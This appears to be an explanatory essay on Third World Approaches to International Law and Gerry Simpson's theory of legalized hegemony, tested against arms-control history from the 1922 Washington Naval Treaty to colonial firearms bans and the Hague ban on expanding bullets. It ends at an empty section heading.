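# Third World Approaches to International Law and legalized hegemony in arms control

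## The school of thought and the legal terms it uses

Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) is a network of legal scholars who study how international law produces and maintains the subordination of formerly colonized peoples. International law, the rules that govern relations between states, comes mostly from treaties and custom. Treaties are written agreements that bind only the states that join them. Custom consists of practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. No world parliament enacts these rules, so their content depends heavily on which states took part in making them. TWAIL scholars argue that colonized peoples had almost no part in making them for most of the law's history, and that the effects have continued since the empires ended.

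Critics make this argument about arms control, among other fields. Some treaties and export arrangements let a few states keep weapons that all others must forgo. Supporters defend this inequality as necessary to keep dangerous weapons scarce. Critics see it as a hierarchy that powerful states have written into law. The international lawyer Gerry Simpson calls this "legalized hegemony", a superior status that law grants to a small group of powerful states.

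### From Bandung to Harvard

"Third World" is a Cold War term for the countries, most of them newly independent, that belonged to neither the Western nor the communist bloc. In 1955 delegates from 29 Asian and African countries met at Bandung in Indonesia and condemned colonialism "in all its manifestations" (Critical Legal Thinking, *TWAIL Coordinates*, 2019). Anghie, Chimni and colleagues, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a recent handbook on TWAIL, trace three later developments to that meeting. The first was the Non-Aligned Movement of states that refused to join either bloc. The second was the acceptance of self-determination, the right of a people to choose its own political status, as binding law. The third was the campaign for a New International Economic Order, a 1970s programme to rewrite trade and investment rules in favour of poorer countries. Otto (2025), in *World peace*,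 counts general disarmament as one of the four parts of the conference's vision of peace, alongside self-determination, non-alignment and friendly cooperation.

The lawyers of that period included R.P. Anand of India, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria and T.O. Elias of Nigeria. Many of them served their new governments as ministers or ambassadors, or sat as international judges. They knew that jurists had used international law to justify conquest, but they regarded this as the misuse of a system whose proper purposes were peace and justice, as the opening lines of the UN Charter stated. Because former colonies now made up a majority of the UN's members, it seemed reasonable to expect that they could change the rules from within and so complete decolonization. Not all of these lawyers felt comfortable in the system. Georges Abi-Saab, one of the most prominent, later compared the work to operating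 behind enemy lines.

The economic programme failed because Western governments opposed it and the oil and debt crises of the 1970s and 1980s weakened the states that had promoted it. New trade and investment regimes based on quite different principles spread in the 1990s, and younger scholars had to explain why formal independence had changed so little. *TWAIL*, a history by one of the participants (Gathii, 2011), dates the present network to spring 1996, when a group of Harvard graduate students began meeting to ask whether a Third World approach to international law was feasible. They held their first conference at Harvard in March 1997. Its vision statement allowed that members might disagree about content and strategy, but they shared a demand to open the discipline to voices from outside Europe and North America and to criticize mainstream scholarship so far as it had helped to reproduce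 domination.

Antony Anghie and B.S. Chimni later named the two generations TWAIL I and TWAIL II. The second admired the first and drew heavily on it, but disagreed about how deep the problem goes. In the view of TWAIL II, colonialism formed international law itself. Jurists developed its central doctrines, including sovereignty, while deciding what Europeans could do to non-Europeans, so repealing a few bad rules would leave the hierarchy in place. A first-generation lawyer could therefore treat a discriminatory weapons treaty as a defect and negotiate for a better one, while a second-generation lawyer would examine the better treaty for the old ranking, expecting it to survive in some new form.

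TWAIL has no formal membership, but its literature is large. Gathii (2020) appended a bibliography of more than 35 pages, covering 1996 to 2019, to his lecture *The Promise of International Law*. In the lecture he attacked the idea that international law is a "view from nowhere" that belongs equally to every country. He pointed to the 66 disputes between states that the International Court of Justice (the UN's main court) completed between 1998 and 2019. Thirty-two law firms or associations from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, appeared in those cases, compared with four from outside the OECD, although 50 of the parties were non-OECD states. These figures do not by themselves show that the rules or the judgments favour anyone, since governments choose their own counsel. TWAIL has the same imbalance, as Anghie and colleagues concede that, with a few exceptions, its best-known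 work comes from scholars who trained or live in the Global North.

### Mutua, Anghie and Chimni

Makau Mutua, a human rights scholar who advised the Harvard group, makes the most sweeping charge, that the whole regime of international law is illegitimate because it legitimizes and sustains the West's plunder of the Third World. In his view, the law's universal application and its promise of order and stability do not make it just. He wants TWAIL to expose the racial hierarchy in international norms and institutions, design an alternative body of law, and end the conditions of underdevelopment. He therefore opposes the current regime rather than international law as such. But his verdict is too broad to help much in judging a particular weapons treaty. If the entire regime is illegitimate, so are both a chemical weapons ban that binds every party alike and a rule that lets five states keep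 nuclear weapons, and a critic of arms control needs a way to distinguish between them.

Anghie asks how European jurists came to class most non-European societies as less than sovereign. The traditional textbook question, how order is possible among equal and sovereign states, did not arise for those societies. His answer, in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*, is that lawyers developed the doctrine of sovereignty while managing colonial relations. Through what he calls the "dynamic of difference", they first defined a gap between civilized and uncivilized peoples and then claimed authority to close it. Gathii regards the book as perhaps the best statement of the school's historical thesis. In his summary, Anghie accepts that present-day law contains real safeguards for Third World states, including the equality of states, but argues that the colonial legacy persists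 alongside them in the rules on economic governance, human rights and the use of force. The argument is strongest as a history of doctrine. Determining whether a rule drafted in 1968 or 2017 works in the same way also requires examining the rule itself.

Chimni, an Indian scholar who works in the Marxist tradition, argues that globalization has harmed the welfare of Third World peoples and that international law helps to legitimize and sustain the unequal structures responsible. Critical Legal Thinking quotes his manifesto for the school, in which he warns of a "threat of recolonisation" and calls for tools to "address the material and ethical concerns of third world peoples". The word "peoples" is important because, by the 1990s, many post-colonial governments had turned on their own populations, often with emergency legislation modelled on laws that colonial rulers had used against native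 protest. TWAIL II scholars therefore stopped treating the Third World government as the natural representative of its people.

For arms control, this means that whether a treaty treats governments alike and whether it leaves people better off are separate questions, and the answers can differ. Of the states represented at Bandung, China, India and Pakistan have since built nuclear weapons, but of these three the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognizes only China as a nuclear-weapon state. An Indian or Pakistani diplomat can call that discrimination with some justification, but an Indian farm worker, or a family living near a test site, would not necessarily gain anything from recognition. An unequal treaty might still spare a population a war, and an equal right to arm might burden it with costs and dangers that it never chose. But a control that blocks a poor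 country's access to civilian technology may harm people who have no interest in weapons.

*Under the Shadow of 'The Bullet'* (2025), a TWAIL essay on the arms trade whose main case is Palestine, uses a measure of this kind. It argues that international law judges the worth of war and peace by the interests of those who make and use weapons, at the expense of the dispossessed people whom the weapons hit. Because the essay is about the arms trade, it does not show that treaties limiting weapons have the same fault.

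### Sovereign equality

All of these arguments rely on sovereign equality, a principle of international law itself, under which all states have the same legal standing, whatever their size, wealth or form of government. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter makes it the basis of the organization. Nauru, with some twelve thousand inhabitants, has one vote in the UN General Assembly, as does India. No treaty binds a state without its consent, and one state's courts generally may not judge another state.

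Sovereign equality gives states equal capacity to hold rights and take on duties, but it does not guarantee them equal rights and duties, let alone equal power. Two states may sign a treaty that requires one to do far more than the other, and lawyers will ordinarily see no breach of sovereign equality, since both were free to refuse. Defenders of unequal arms-control treaties rely on this point. TWAIL scholars reply by asking how free the weaker party was, and by looking at how equal terms work in practice.

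TWAIL scholars often cite bilateral investment treaties as an example of equal terms with unequal effects. Each government accepts the same duties towards the other's investors, but companies from the poor country seldom invest in the rich one, so only one side makes much use of its rights. The usual treaty also lets a company sue the host government, but not the reverse. An arms-control agreement can have the same structure. If every state promises not to build a certain weapon after a given date but may keep existing stocks, the burden falls almost entirely on states that had not built the weapon by then, even though the wording is identical for all.

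The Charter also departs openly from formal equality by giving five states permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council. Simpson's theory addresses this sort of arrangement, where the inequality is in the text of the law and does not have to be inferred from its effects.

### Arms control and disarmament

Arms control limits how many weapons a state may have, what types it may have, where it may deploy or test them, and to whom it may transfer them. The aim is to make weapons less dangerous, on the assumption that they will continue to exist. Disarmament means eliminating one category of weapons or all of them. Politicians use the two terms loosely, and a single treaty can contain both. Non-proliferation measures, which are meant to stop a weapon from spreading to new states, are a kind of arms control.

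Arms control and disarmament can each be equal or unequal, although Bandung's call for general disarmament may suggest that disarmament is the equal one. The New START treaty of 2010 was arms control, and it set the United States and Russia the same ceiling of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 imposed very unequal disarmament, stripping Germany of tanks and military aircraft while the victors kept theirs. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is disarmament on equal terms, since it obliges every party to destroy its stocks. The critics object to rules that sort states into classes with different rights. They criticize non-proliferation most because it has to draw a line between states that already have a weapon and states that do not, and because that line tends to stay where it was first drawn.

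### Who makes the arms-control critique

The critique combines work from several schools, none of which has produced a complete TWAIL theory of arms control. TWAIL lawyers contribute the history, the suspicion of universal language and the attention to peoples. Simpson, a critical international lawyer who studies the legal position of great powers and outlaws, explains how law can confer rank. Scholars of international relations, a branch of political science, have done much of the close work on nuclear weapons. Shampa Biswas studies the nuclear order from a postcolonial standpoint, and Sidra Hamidi studies how governments argue over who counts as a nuclear state.

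The most recent survey of the field, *Research Handbook on Third World Approaches to International Law* (Anghie, Chimni and colleagues, 2025), gives very little space to arms control. None of its 50 chapters, whose subjects include the law of the sea, sovereign debt and the family, has arms control, disarmament or nuclear weapons in its title, and Simpson, Biswas and Hamidi are not among the contributors. Otto's chapter comes closest, with general disarmament as one of its four themes. Other chapters cover the use of force and the law of armed conflict, which governs how armies may fight, not which weapons a state may own. *The law of armed conflict* (Burgis-Kasthala, 2025) recommends two techniques that would be easy to apply to weapons treaties: reading present rules in light of their colonial past, and questioning the paired categories on which the standard accounts rest.

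The gap should not be overstated. Anghie and colleagues say that circumstances kept out several topics they had wanted to include, and that not every contributor would accept the label of TWAIL scholar, so a missing name is weak evidence of where somebody stands. Simpson is best treated as close to the school but outside it, with a theory that suits its purposes. Bedjaoui and Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka, both of whom Critical Legal Thinking places in the first generation, TWAIL I, were judges of the World Court when it gave its opinion on nuclear weapons in 1996.

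## How law can give great powers a higher status

Lassa Oppenheim, whose treatise on international law was a standard English text in the early twentieth century, held that the position of the great powers, however important, rested on no legal rule. Anyone who thought otherwise, he wrote, "confounds political with legal inequality". On this view, a large state can bully a small one, but the two have the same rank in law. Simpson (2004), in *Great powers and outlaw states*, disagrees, arguing that since 1815 states have built two kinds of rank into international law while continuing to affirm that all states are equal. The first is legalized hegemony, the special prerogatives of the great powers. The second is anti-pluralism, the practice of ranking states by their internal politics, morals or temperament and withholding rights from those at the bottom. A state that others treat as having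 forfeited ordinary sovereign rights in this way is an outlaw state.

### Three kinds of equality

"Equality" has several meanings here, and a rule can breach one while respecting the rest. Simpson's 2013 chapter *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, which returns to his earlier argument, distinguishes formal, legislative and existential equality. It appeared in a yearbook that Nijman and Werner (2013) edited in honour of Pieter Kooijmans, a Dutch judge of the World Court who wrote a 1964 study of the legal equality of states.

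Formal equality means that every state has the same standing before a court. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the Security Council may set terms for states that have not joined the Statute but want to use the Court, but those terms may not put the parties to a case on an unequal footing. In 1992, when Nauru was suing Australia over Nauru's phosphate lands, Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen wrote that whatever else lawyers disputed about the equality of states, it had always applied to their position before the Court. This modest kind of equality entitles a state only to vindicate the rights it already has. If a treaty allows one party a missile and forbids it to another, a judge who enforces that difference still treats the two equally. Even James Lorimer, a nineteenth-century Scottish jurist who thought history had refuted the grander versions of the principle, could accept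 equality of this kind.

Legislative equality concerns how rules are made. In its weaker version, no rule binds a state without its consent. In its stronger version, states also have an equal say in drafting treaties, setting up organizations and forming custom. Simpson finds challenges to both. Lawyers challenge the weaker version when they claim that certain treaties and universal norms bind even states that have not agreed to them. Unequal voting in international organizations compromises the stronger version, as does the doctrine of "specially affected" states, which gives more weight to the practice of the states with most at stake when judges decide whether a custom exists.

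Existential equality is a state's right to exist, free from forcible intervention, and to choose its own form of government. Human rights law and international criminal law now limit this right. The World Court upheld it when Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contra rebels. The judges held that a state does not break international law merely by adhering to a particular doctrine.

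Legalized hegemony mainly reduces legislative equality, because it gives a privileged group a larger share in making and applying the rules. Anti-pluralism reduces existential equality, because it makes a state's protection from interference depend on what others think of its government. The two overlap when the privileged group also decides which states are outlaws and authorizes force against them. Formal equality tends to survive both, which helps explain how lawyers can still call the system equal. For example, Nicaragua won its case against the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1986, but the United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment.

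### When power becomes legal privilege

Legalized hegemony, as Simpson defines it, requires an international society, meaning a group of states with some common rules and institutions, and within it "a powerful elite of states". A lone superpower that does as it likes would not qualify. Minor powers must recognize the elite's superior status "as a political fact", and this recognition must give rise to "certain constitutional privileges, rights and duties". The elite's members must also deal with one another as rough equals.

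Legalized hegemony differs from mere power mainly in that other states recognize it. A strong state that invades a weak one over the protests of other states has used its power but gained no status. But if those states have accepted a procedure that lets it block any response, its advantage has become a legal position, which it holds even when it is not using force and may keep long after its relative strength has declined. Legalized hegemony also involves duties. According to his 2013 summary, law has both legitimized and limited the great powers' prerogatives, so unlimited dominance would also fall outside the theory.

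Recognition is an easy test to meet, though. A government can recognize a rank as a fact while resenting it, or because the consequences of refusing would be too severe. The German jurist Heinrich Triepel set a stricter test in 1938, speaking of hegemony only where a feeling of oppression had changed into one of "joyful subordination". Kooijmans wanted the law to recognize power only where "power is of service to the law", and he tied the great powers' prerogatives to their special responsibilities. Simpson requires neither willing subordination nor useful service, so an arrangement can meet all his conditions and still be unjust or do no good.

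### Vienna, The Hague and San Francisco

The powers that had defeated Napoleon settled the terms of peace at Vienna in 1815 largely among themselves. The congress never met as a full assembly of states. Its leading delegations agreed on a text and invited other rulers to accede. By acceding, those rulers gave the recognition that the definition requires, although they had little chance to change what they were recognizing. Within a few years the privileged group consisted of Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia.

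Equality among the great powers was partly a fiction. *The legacy of the wars for the international system* quotes an observer of the time who thought that the balance of power had gone and that two "colossi", England and Russia, now dominated Europe. This view fits Simpson's claim that the great powers' equality, at Vienna and again in 1945, was a political norm that did not reflect their actual strength.

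Austria, Prussia and Russia, as the Holy Alliance, soon claimed a further right to intervene against revolutions in other states. They reasoned that it was better to destroy a future Napoleon before he took power than to fight him across Europe afterwards. This claim joined the two hierarchies, since a few great powers were asserting a right to act against states because of how they governed themselves. Other great powers disparaged the idea. When the alliance turned its attention to the Americas, the United States replied with the Monroe Doctrine, which warned the European powers not to extend their political system there. The alliance's claim never won general recognition, and the revolutions of the mid-nineteenth century overthrew the regimes that had made it.

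At the second Hague Peace Conference, in 1907, the great powers proposed a standing court of seventeen judges on which eight of them would always have a seat, while the other states took turns for shorter periods. The weaker states refused. Janssen (2025) recounts in *Law, Peace and Status* that Rui Barbosa, Brazil's leading delegate, headed a Latin American coalition against the plan. Mitchell (2022) adds in *Recentering the World* that China's delegates joined other marginalized states for the first time in resisting great-power initiatives. The delegates approved a draft for the court but could not agree on how to choose its judges, so it never opened. The great powers were as strong after the vote as before it, but they could not turn that strength into permanent seats without the other states' recognition.

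The resistance was incomplete and partly self-interested. The same conference adopted a convention for an international prize court, which would hear disputes over ships captured in war. The same eight powers would always sit on it. That convention never came into force either. According to Janssen, Brazil's campaign against ranking states strengthened its own position as a regional power and, paradoxically, its relations with the United States, its main opponent at the conference.

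Simpson's standard case is the five permanent members of the Security Council under the UN Charter of 1945. In 1943 the wartime allies had promised an organization based on "the sovereign equality of all peace-loving states", a phrase that affirms equality but suggests that some states might not deserve it. According to Forethought's *Research note on the UN Charter*, the Big Four (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) agreed a first draft at Dumbarton Oaks between August and October 1944, including the Council's composition and powers. The broad outline was therefore settled before most of the founding members met at San Francisco. The veto was less certain. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) shows that governments debated throughout the drafting whether there should be one, how far it should reach, and how many states and which ones should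 hold it.

Smaller states objected at San Francisco, but they signed. *The Great Powers, sovereign equality and the making of the United Nations*, a chapter of Simpson (2004), examines how legalized hegemony gained legitimacy there despite their reluctance and anxieties. The result meets every part of Simpson's definition. The Charter sets out the five great powers' privileges and the Security Council's primary responsibility for keeping the peace, and it gives each of them the same veto, although China and France were far weaker than the United States in 1945. A contemporary article in Time's *International* section observed that the Charter solemnly affirmed the equality of all states "although the whole structure of the organization denies it". In *Power Politics and International Organization*, the American lawyer Herbert Briggs wrote that one of the Charter's outstanding characteristics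 was its recognition of "the actual and legal inequality" of its members. He thus accepted that the inequality was legal, which Oppenheim had denied.

### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

An arms control treaty can rank states by how much weaponry it allows each of them. On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships, in practice battleships and battlecruisers. Article IV of the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) capped total replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio among the first three was 5:5:3, with France and Italy at about 1.67 each.

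Popular accounts sometimes get the figures wrong. A U.S. Navy history page gives the limits as 500,000 and 300,000 tons, which are in the right ratio but are not the actual limits. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives the ratio as 15:15:10, which would have allowed Japan 350,000 tons.

The totals came from bargaining over ships that already existed or were nearly complete. Japan wanted to keep the new battleship *Mutsu*. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the compromise let Japan keep it in exchange for scrapping more of its older ships, let the Americans finish *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, and let the British, who had no battleships under construction, build two. The parties also gave up their other capital-ship programmes, and no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

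Japan had reasons to accept the lower figure. According to the National WWII Museum, its navy minister and chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would also cap the American fleet and make it less of a threat in the Pacific. If the race went on, the United States could outbuild Japan several times over. The parties also agreed not to add to the fortifications at many of their Pacific bases, which made it harder for the Americans and the British to fight near Japan. But many Japanese officers had insisted on 70 per cent of the American tonnage, and the treaty gave Japan 60. On a ceiling of 525,000 tons, the difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the maximum size. The officers had strategic arguments for the higher figure, but the ratio also became a grievance about national standing. In the 1930s Japan demanded a common upper limit for the leading navies. When the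 others would not agree, it gave notice in December 1934 that it would terminate the treaty. Under its own terms, the treaty lapsed for all five parties at the end of 1936.

Whether this was legalized hegemony depends on which states one takes as the elite. If the elite is all five parties, the treaty fails the condition of rough equality inside the group, because its main purpose was to fix unequal shares. If the elite is only the United States and Britain, the treaty meets that condition, because their tonnage limits were equal, and Japan, France and Italy recognized their superior position by signing. But the constitutional privilege is hard to find, because the Americans and the British gained no authority over Japan and no part in its decisions, and they accepted ceilings themselves. Japan could also end the treaty for all parties by giving two years' notice, which it did.

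States outside the treaty had even less to recognize. Argentina, Brazil and Chile all owned modern battleships, and no clause limited how many more they could have. The parties came closest to ruling outsiders when they restricted their own exports. They promised not to transfer their warships to other navies, and not to build warships for foreign customers that exceeded the treaty's size limits. These promises mattered to countries without large shipyards, but they bound only the sellers.

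The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is better described as an unequal bargain among great powers than as legalized hegemony in Simpson's sense. The NPT, by contrast, sets no ceiling on the nuclear weapons of its five recognized nuclear-weapon states and forbids such weapons to every other party. Both treaties rank states, but in 1922 the top-ranked states limited themselves, and the lower-ranked states were strong enough to leave. A TWAIL critic who treated every unequal number in a treaty as hegemony would miss this difference. Defenders of unequal treaties should also note that Japan's lower rank became a reason to leave, even though Japan had consented, received real benefits and faced no outlaw label.

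### Describing hierarchy or defending it

Simpson wrote most of his book in 1999, but it appeared in 2004, a year after the United States and Britain invaded Iraq without clear authority from the Security Council. The timing affected how critics read it. By Simpson's account, *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (Sellers, 2005), a review in the *American Journal of International Law*, suggested that Simpson had written a book-length justification for the war. The charge was odd, because Simpson had publicly called the invasion illegal. Another critic, Tony Carty, implied that Simpson had chosen advocacy over critique when he condemned the war, because his book described a legal order made up of great powers and pariahs and had thereby conceded that great powers could lawfully act against outlaws.

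Simpson was at first inclined to dismiss Sellers's review as a misreading, but on reflection he granted that the book could be read in ways he had not intended. He had meant it as a critique, showing how a legal order that advertised equality had long accommodated hegemony and empire. But the same history could also be read as neutral description, in which case Iraq was to be expected, or even as a legal argument that the great powers' long practice of intervening against outlaws had made such intervention lawful. He also found several of Carty's other criticisms persuasive, including that the book relied too much on international relations theory, lacked a clear view of hegemony in Triepel's sense, and did not do justice to the detail of diplomatic history. He saw promise in Carty's suggestion that states earn authority and cannot simply announce it in legal form.

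He refused to escape the difficulty by going back to Oppenheim and saying that he had described only politics, and that the law remained equal. He wrote that this distinction gave lawyers too much comfort, since it let them deplore how awful diplomacy was while admiring their own norms as upright. He kept his central claim that constitutional hierarchies exist throughout the legal order and permit great powers to do things that weaker states may not.

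Sellers's reading has more support than Simpson's good intentions might suggest, because customary law develops from what states do. A history of great powers repeatedly intervening against states they considered outlaws is also half the evidence for a customary right to do so. The other half is a general belief that the law allows it, and Simpson can answer Sellers on this point because, by his definition, superior strength becomes legal status only if weaker states recognize it. Many governments and the great majority of international lawyers rejected the official case for the Iraq war, and in 2013 Simpson took that response as a sign that legalized hegemony has limits. On this reading of his theory, the Iraq war was much like the Holy Alliance, an attempt by a breakaway group to extend its privileges.

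Simpson sees a tension from the beginning between a hegemony bound by institutions and a looser one, so he does not regard attempts at the looser kind as mere departures from an orderly system. When Churchill and Roosevelt met off Newfoundland in August 1941 to draft the Atlantic Charter, Churchill's text called for an "effective international organization", but the final version spoke more loosely of a general system of security. NATO's members in Kosovo in 1999, and the Americans and the British in Iraq, appealed to the looser kind when the Security Council would not act.

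Lawyers have since tried to hold the institutional kind of legalized hegemony to legal standards, with uneven results. Simpson compares several cases in which judges considered Security Council decisions. He calls the scrutiny negligible in the Lockerbie case at the World Court and intrusive in *Kadi*, where the European Union's highest court struck down the Union's measures implementing UN sanctions against a Saudi businessman. The Charter's text does little to settle how far such limits go, since the Council's strongest powers depend on its finding a "threat to the peace". When Simpson once asked a group of military officers from the Asia-Pacific region what that phrase meant, all but one gave examples such as aggression, terrorism or human rights violations, and the other said it meant whatever the Council said it meant.

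The theory identifies legal rank and explains how states acquire it. Simpson's tone is plainly critical, but the definition includes no test for whether a given hierarchy is justified. TWAIL scholars who use it to condemn a treaty therefore have to add a premise, such as that the weaker parties had no real choice or that the rule harms their peoples. Someone defending the treaty also has to add a premise.

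Simpson himself sees some merit in the defence. He ends the 2013 chapter with climate change, where twenty-five countries then produced more than 80 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions and a small club of them might agree on cuts that all states together never would. He asks, without settling the question, what follows if some action is so urgent that sovereign equality becomes "an obstacle to planetary survival". He takes from Kooijmans the principle that any criterion for giving some states more weight should apply to all states equally and have a rational basis in law. A club open to every country above a fixed level of emissions could satisfy that principle. The permanent membership of the Security Council would be harder to justify on it, since the Charter lists the five members by name and gives no standard by which another state could qualify or one of the five could lose its seat.

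## Colonial controls on weapons and the idea of uncivilized states

Before the First World War, European lawyers used a standard they called civilization to decide whether a state qualified for full legal standing. A government that met it could deal with the European powers as an equal, while one that fell short might have to let foreign consuls try foreigners on its soil. Peoples whom the lawyers ranked lower still could lose their territory. Anghie's history of this test is the main support for the claim that modern arms control has colonial roots.

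### Vitoria and the standard of civilization

Anghie begins with Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian who lectured at Salamanca in 1539 on whether Spain had any right to the Americas. Vitoria rejected the usual justifications. He argued that the pope had no worldly authority to give the land away, that the emperor did not rule the world, and that people did not lose their property by being unbelievers. The Indians had towns, magistrates and laws, which he took to show that they had reason and truly owned what they held.

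Vitoria held that because the Indians had reason, natural law bound them as it bound Spaniards, and that it gave every people a right to travel, trade and preach. In his view, if the Indians drove out peaceful Spaniards, they committed a wrong, and the Spaniards could defend themselves and, if the resistance continued, wage war and take territory. Spaniards could also use force to stop human sacrifice and cannibalism. In Anghie's reading, this is the first form of the dynamic of difference, since Vitoria admitted the Indians to a universal legal order whose content matched Spanish practice, found them in breach of it, and gave Spain the authority to correct them.

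Vitoria also wrote that Indians who fought armed strangers out of fear might be acting in innocent ignorance. A war could then be just on both sides, and the Spaniards had to limit their response. This weakens the claim that he wrote only to justify conquest more than it weakens Anghie's argument, which is about who wrote the rules and who decided when they had been broken.

Nineteenth-century jurists mostly gave up natural law and held that states made international law by consent. They then had to decide which communities counted as states. Lorimer divided humanity into civilized, barbarous and savage peoples, and reserved full recognition for the first group. John Westlake, a Cambridge professor, asked whether a people had a government under which Europeans could live much as they did at home. Like Vitoria, he judged a society partly by how it received European visitors.

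The standard of civilization required a state to protect foreigners' lives and property, run working courts, keep up diplomatic relations and observe the laws of war. According to the Oxford Politics Blog, the laws of war served partly to distinguish "civilised" Europe from everyone else. A state could meet the standard, as Japan did by rewriting its legal codes, but the Western powers decided when Japan had done enough. They gave up their consular courts there in 1899.

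If weapons law followed the same pattern, its texts should define a gap between civilized and uncivilized peoples and include a claim of authority to close it. That claim is harder to extend to weapons, because a colonial government might want its subjects to adopt its courts and customs but did not want them to acquire its rifles.

### The Brussels Act of 1890

The General Act of the Brussels Conference, which seventeen governments signed on 2 July 1890, was chiefly a treaty against the African slave trade. The English text in the United States Statutes at Large, *General Act—Slave Trade*, opens with the aims of ending that trade, protecting the "aboriginal population" and securing for Africa "the benefits of peace and civilization". Article I lists seven means. The first is to build up administration in territories under "civilized nations", and the last is to restrict imports of firearms.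 Under Article II, the powers' fortified stations have a duty to the Africans under their rule "to raise them to civilization and bring about the extinction of barbarous customs". The article closely matches Anghie's pattern, and its examples of such customs are cannibalism and human sacrifice, which Vitoria had also used 350 years earlier.

The stated reason for the arms ban, in the British translation in The London Gazette, was the "pernicious and preponderating part" that firearms played in the slave trade and in wars between "native tribes". Article VIII closed a band of Africa from 20° north to 22° south to firearms, especially rifles and other improved weapons. The band ran from coast to coast and included islands up to 100 nautical miles offshore. All of present-day South Africa, with its British colonies and Boer republics, lay outside it.

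Within the zone, importers had to deposit every gun in a public warehouse at their own expense. Officials could release for ordinary sale only common gunpowder and unrifled flintlock muskets, which European armies had long abandoned. They could not allow even these into districts where the slave trade continued. Rifles, magazine guns and breech-loaders stayed in the warehouse unless an exception applied.

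The exceptions mostly suited Europeans. Colonial governments could arm their own forces as they chose. An individual could obtain a modern rifle if he guaranteed that he would not pass it on, and a traveller could obtain one if he produced a declaration from his government that he needed it for self-defence. Officials stamped each of these guns and issued a five-year licence. A coastal power also had to let arms through to another member's landlocked territory if they were for its authorities, for named persons, or for troops guarding missions and trading posts. Inland rulers who had not joined the Act could not claim this right of transit.

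None of these exceptions mentions race, and an African who satisfied the official in charge might in principle have qualified. The Act's articles on liquor were more explicit. The French text in The Gazette allows spirits into the prohibition area only for the non-native population. The powers later used the same language about guns. A protocol in the UK Treaty Series (1908) suspended all imports and sales to "natives" of firearms, even flintlocks, and of ammunition and powder within a set zone for four years.

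The only African ruler among the signatories was the Sultan of Zanzibar, and a British and a German diplomat signed for him. The "Independent State of the Congo" was the personal domain of King Leopold II of Belgium. Its army was called the Force Publique, the same phrase the French text of the Act uses for the government forces exempt from the ban. That army became notorious for killing and mutilating villagers who failed to deliver enough rubber.

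Still, the anti-slavery motive was real. Cooper, in *Submission to Committees on Arms Export Controls*, his 2011 evidence to British MPs, credits a campaign across Europe rooted in ethical concern for the colonized. The terms partly support this, since the rules on muskets were strictest where slaving continued. But the ban on rifles covered the whole zone, including areas without slaving, which a second motive explains better. Cooper quotes a British colonial official who did not want to have to pacify a continent whose population was mostly "armed with first-class breech-loading rifles".

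Commercial rivalry also shaped the agreement. If a government had stopped only its own merchants, their customers would have bought from foreign competitors, so each government had a reason to want a common ban. The exemption for flintlocks preserved a market for the cheap muskets that workshops in Liège and elsewhere made for Africa.

The powers soon claimed authority beyond the treaty's terms. The warehouse rules applied only in the members' own possessions and protectorates. According to Hansard, when the British government was asked in Parliament in June 1894 about parts of East Africa that were neither, it answered that it could stop the arms traffic wherever it could exercise control through native chiefs. A review in Connections of Emrys Chew's history of the Indian Ocean arms trade, however, reports his finding that enforcement was uneven, and that an earlier blockade of the Swahili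 coast, in 1888–89, had merely shifted the trade north to Arabia and the Somali coast.

### Expanding bullets at The Hague

The dum-dum, a rifle bullet that expands on impact and makes a larger wound, takes its name from the British arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta. British officers in India had complained that the army's new small-calibre bullet passed straight through attackers without stopping them. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, most governments wanted to ban expanding bullets as needlessly cruel. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) attributes the spirit of the negotiations to growing concern about the horrors of new military technology.

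Sir John Ardagh, a British military delegate, defended the bullet by arguing that a civilized soldier goes to the ambulance when a small bullet hits him, but a "savage" keeps coming after two or three wounds. Such a man, he told the conference, cuts off your head before anyone can explain that he is violating its decisions. A Russian delegate replied that both enemies were human beings and deserved the same treatment. Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban, and Portugal abstained.

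The British government was no more candid at home. In July 1899 the Irish MP John Dillon asked whether its latest bullet was also designed to expand on impact. According to Hansard, the minister, George Wyndham, declined to debate the matter through question and answer. He refused to publish the army's experiments but assured members that the humanitarian aspect had not been overlooked.

The colonial argument may also have been partly a cover. British diplomatic correspondence suggests that in 1868, when governments banned small explosive projectiles at St Petersburg, Britain did want to keep its freedom in imperial wars. By 1899 it also wanted advanced ammunition to use against European armies, because it was short of soldiers, and it talked of savages to avoid saying so. Even if the argument was a pretext, Ardagh evidently thought it was respectable, but most of his colleagues did not accept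 it.

The Hague declaration on expanding bullets left colonial enemies unprotected because it applied only to wars between its parties. It prohibited bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", but a party could still fire them at people who had not joined, and nobody had invited the peoples of the Indian frontier or the Sudan. The restriction to parties was a normal rule of reciprocity at the time, and it did not follow race exactly, since China, Japan, Persia, Siam and the Ottoman Empire all had delegates at The Hague. Its burden nevertheless fell on communities that Europeans did not recognize as states.

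Britain joined the declaration in 1907. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, write that it has since become customary law, so the old exclusion no longer lets a state avoid the ban because its enemy never signed. The language of barbarity lasted longer, and by the First World War Europeans were using it against one another. Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use*, describes how governments in both world wars used the dum-dum label to condemn their enemies, and reproduces a German postcard of about 1916 that accuses France.

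### The conventions of 1919 and 1925

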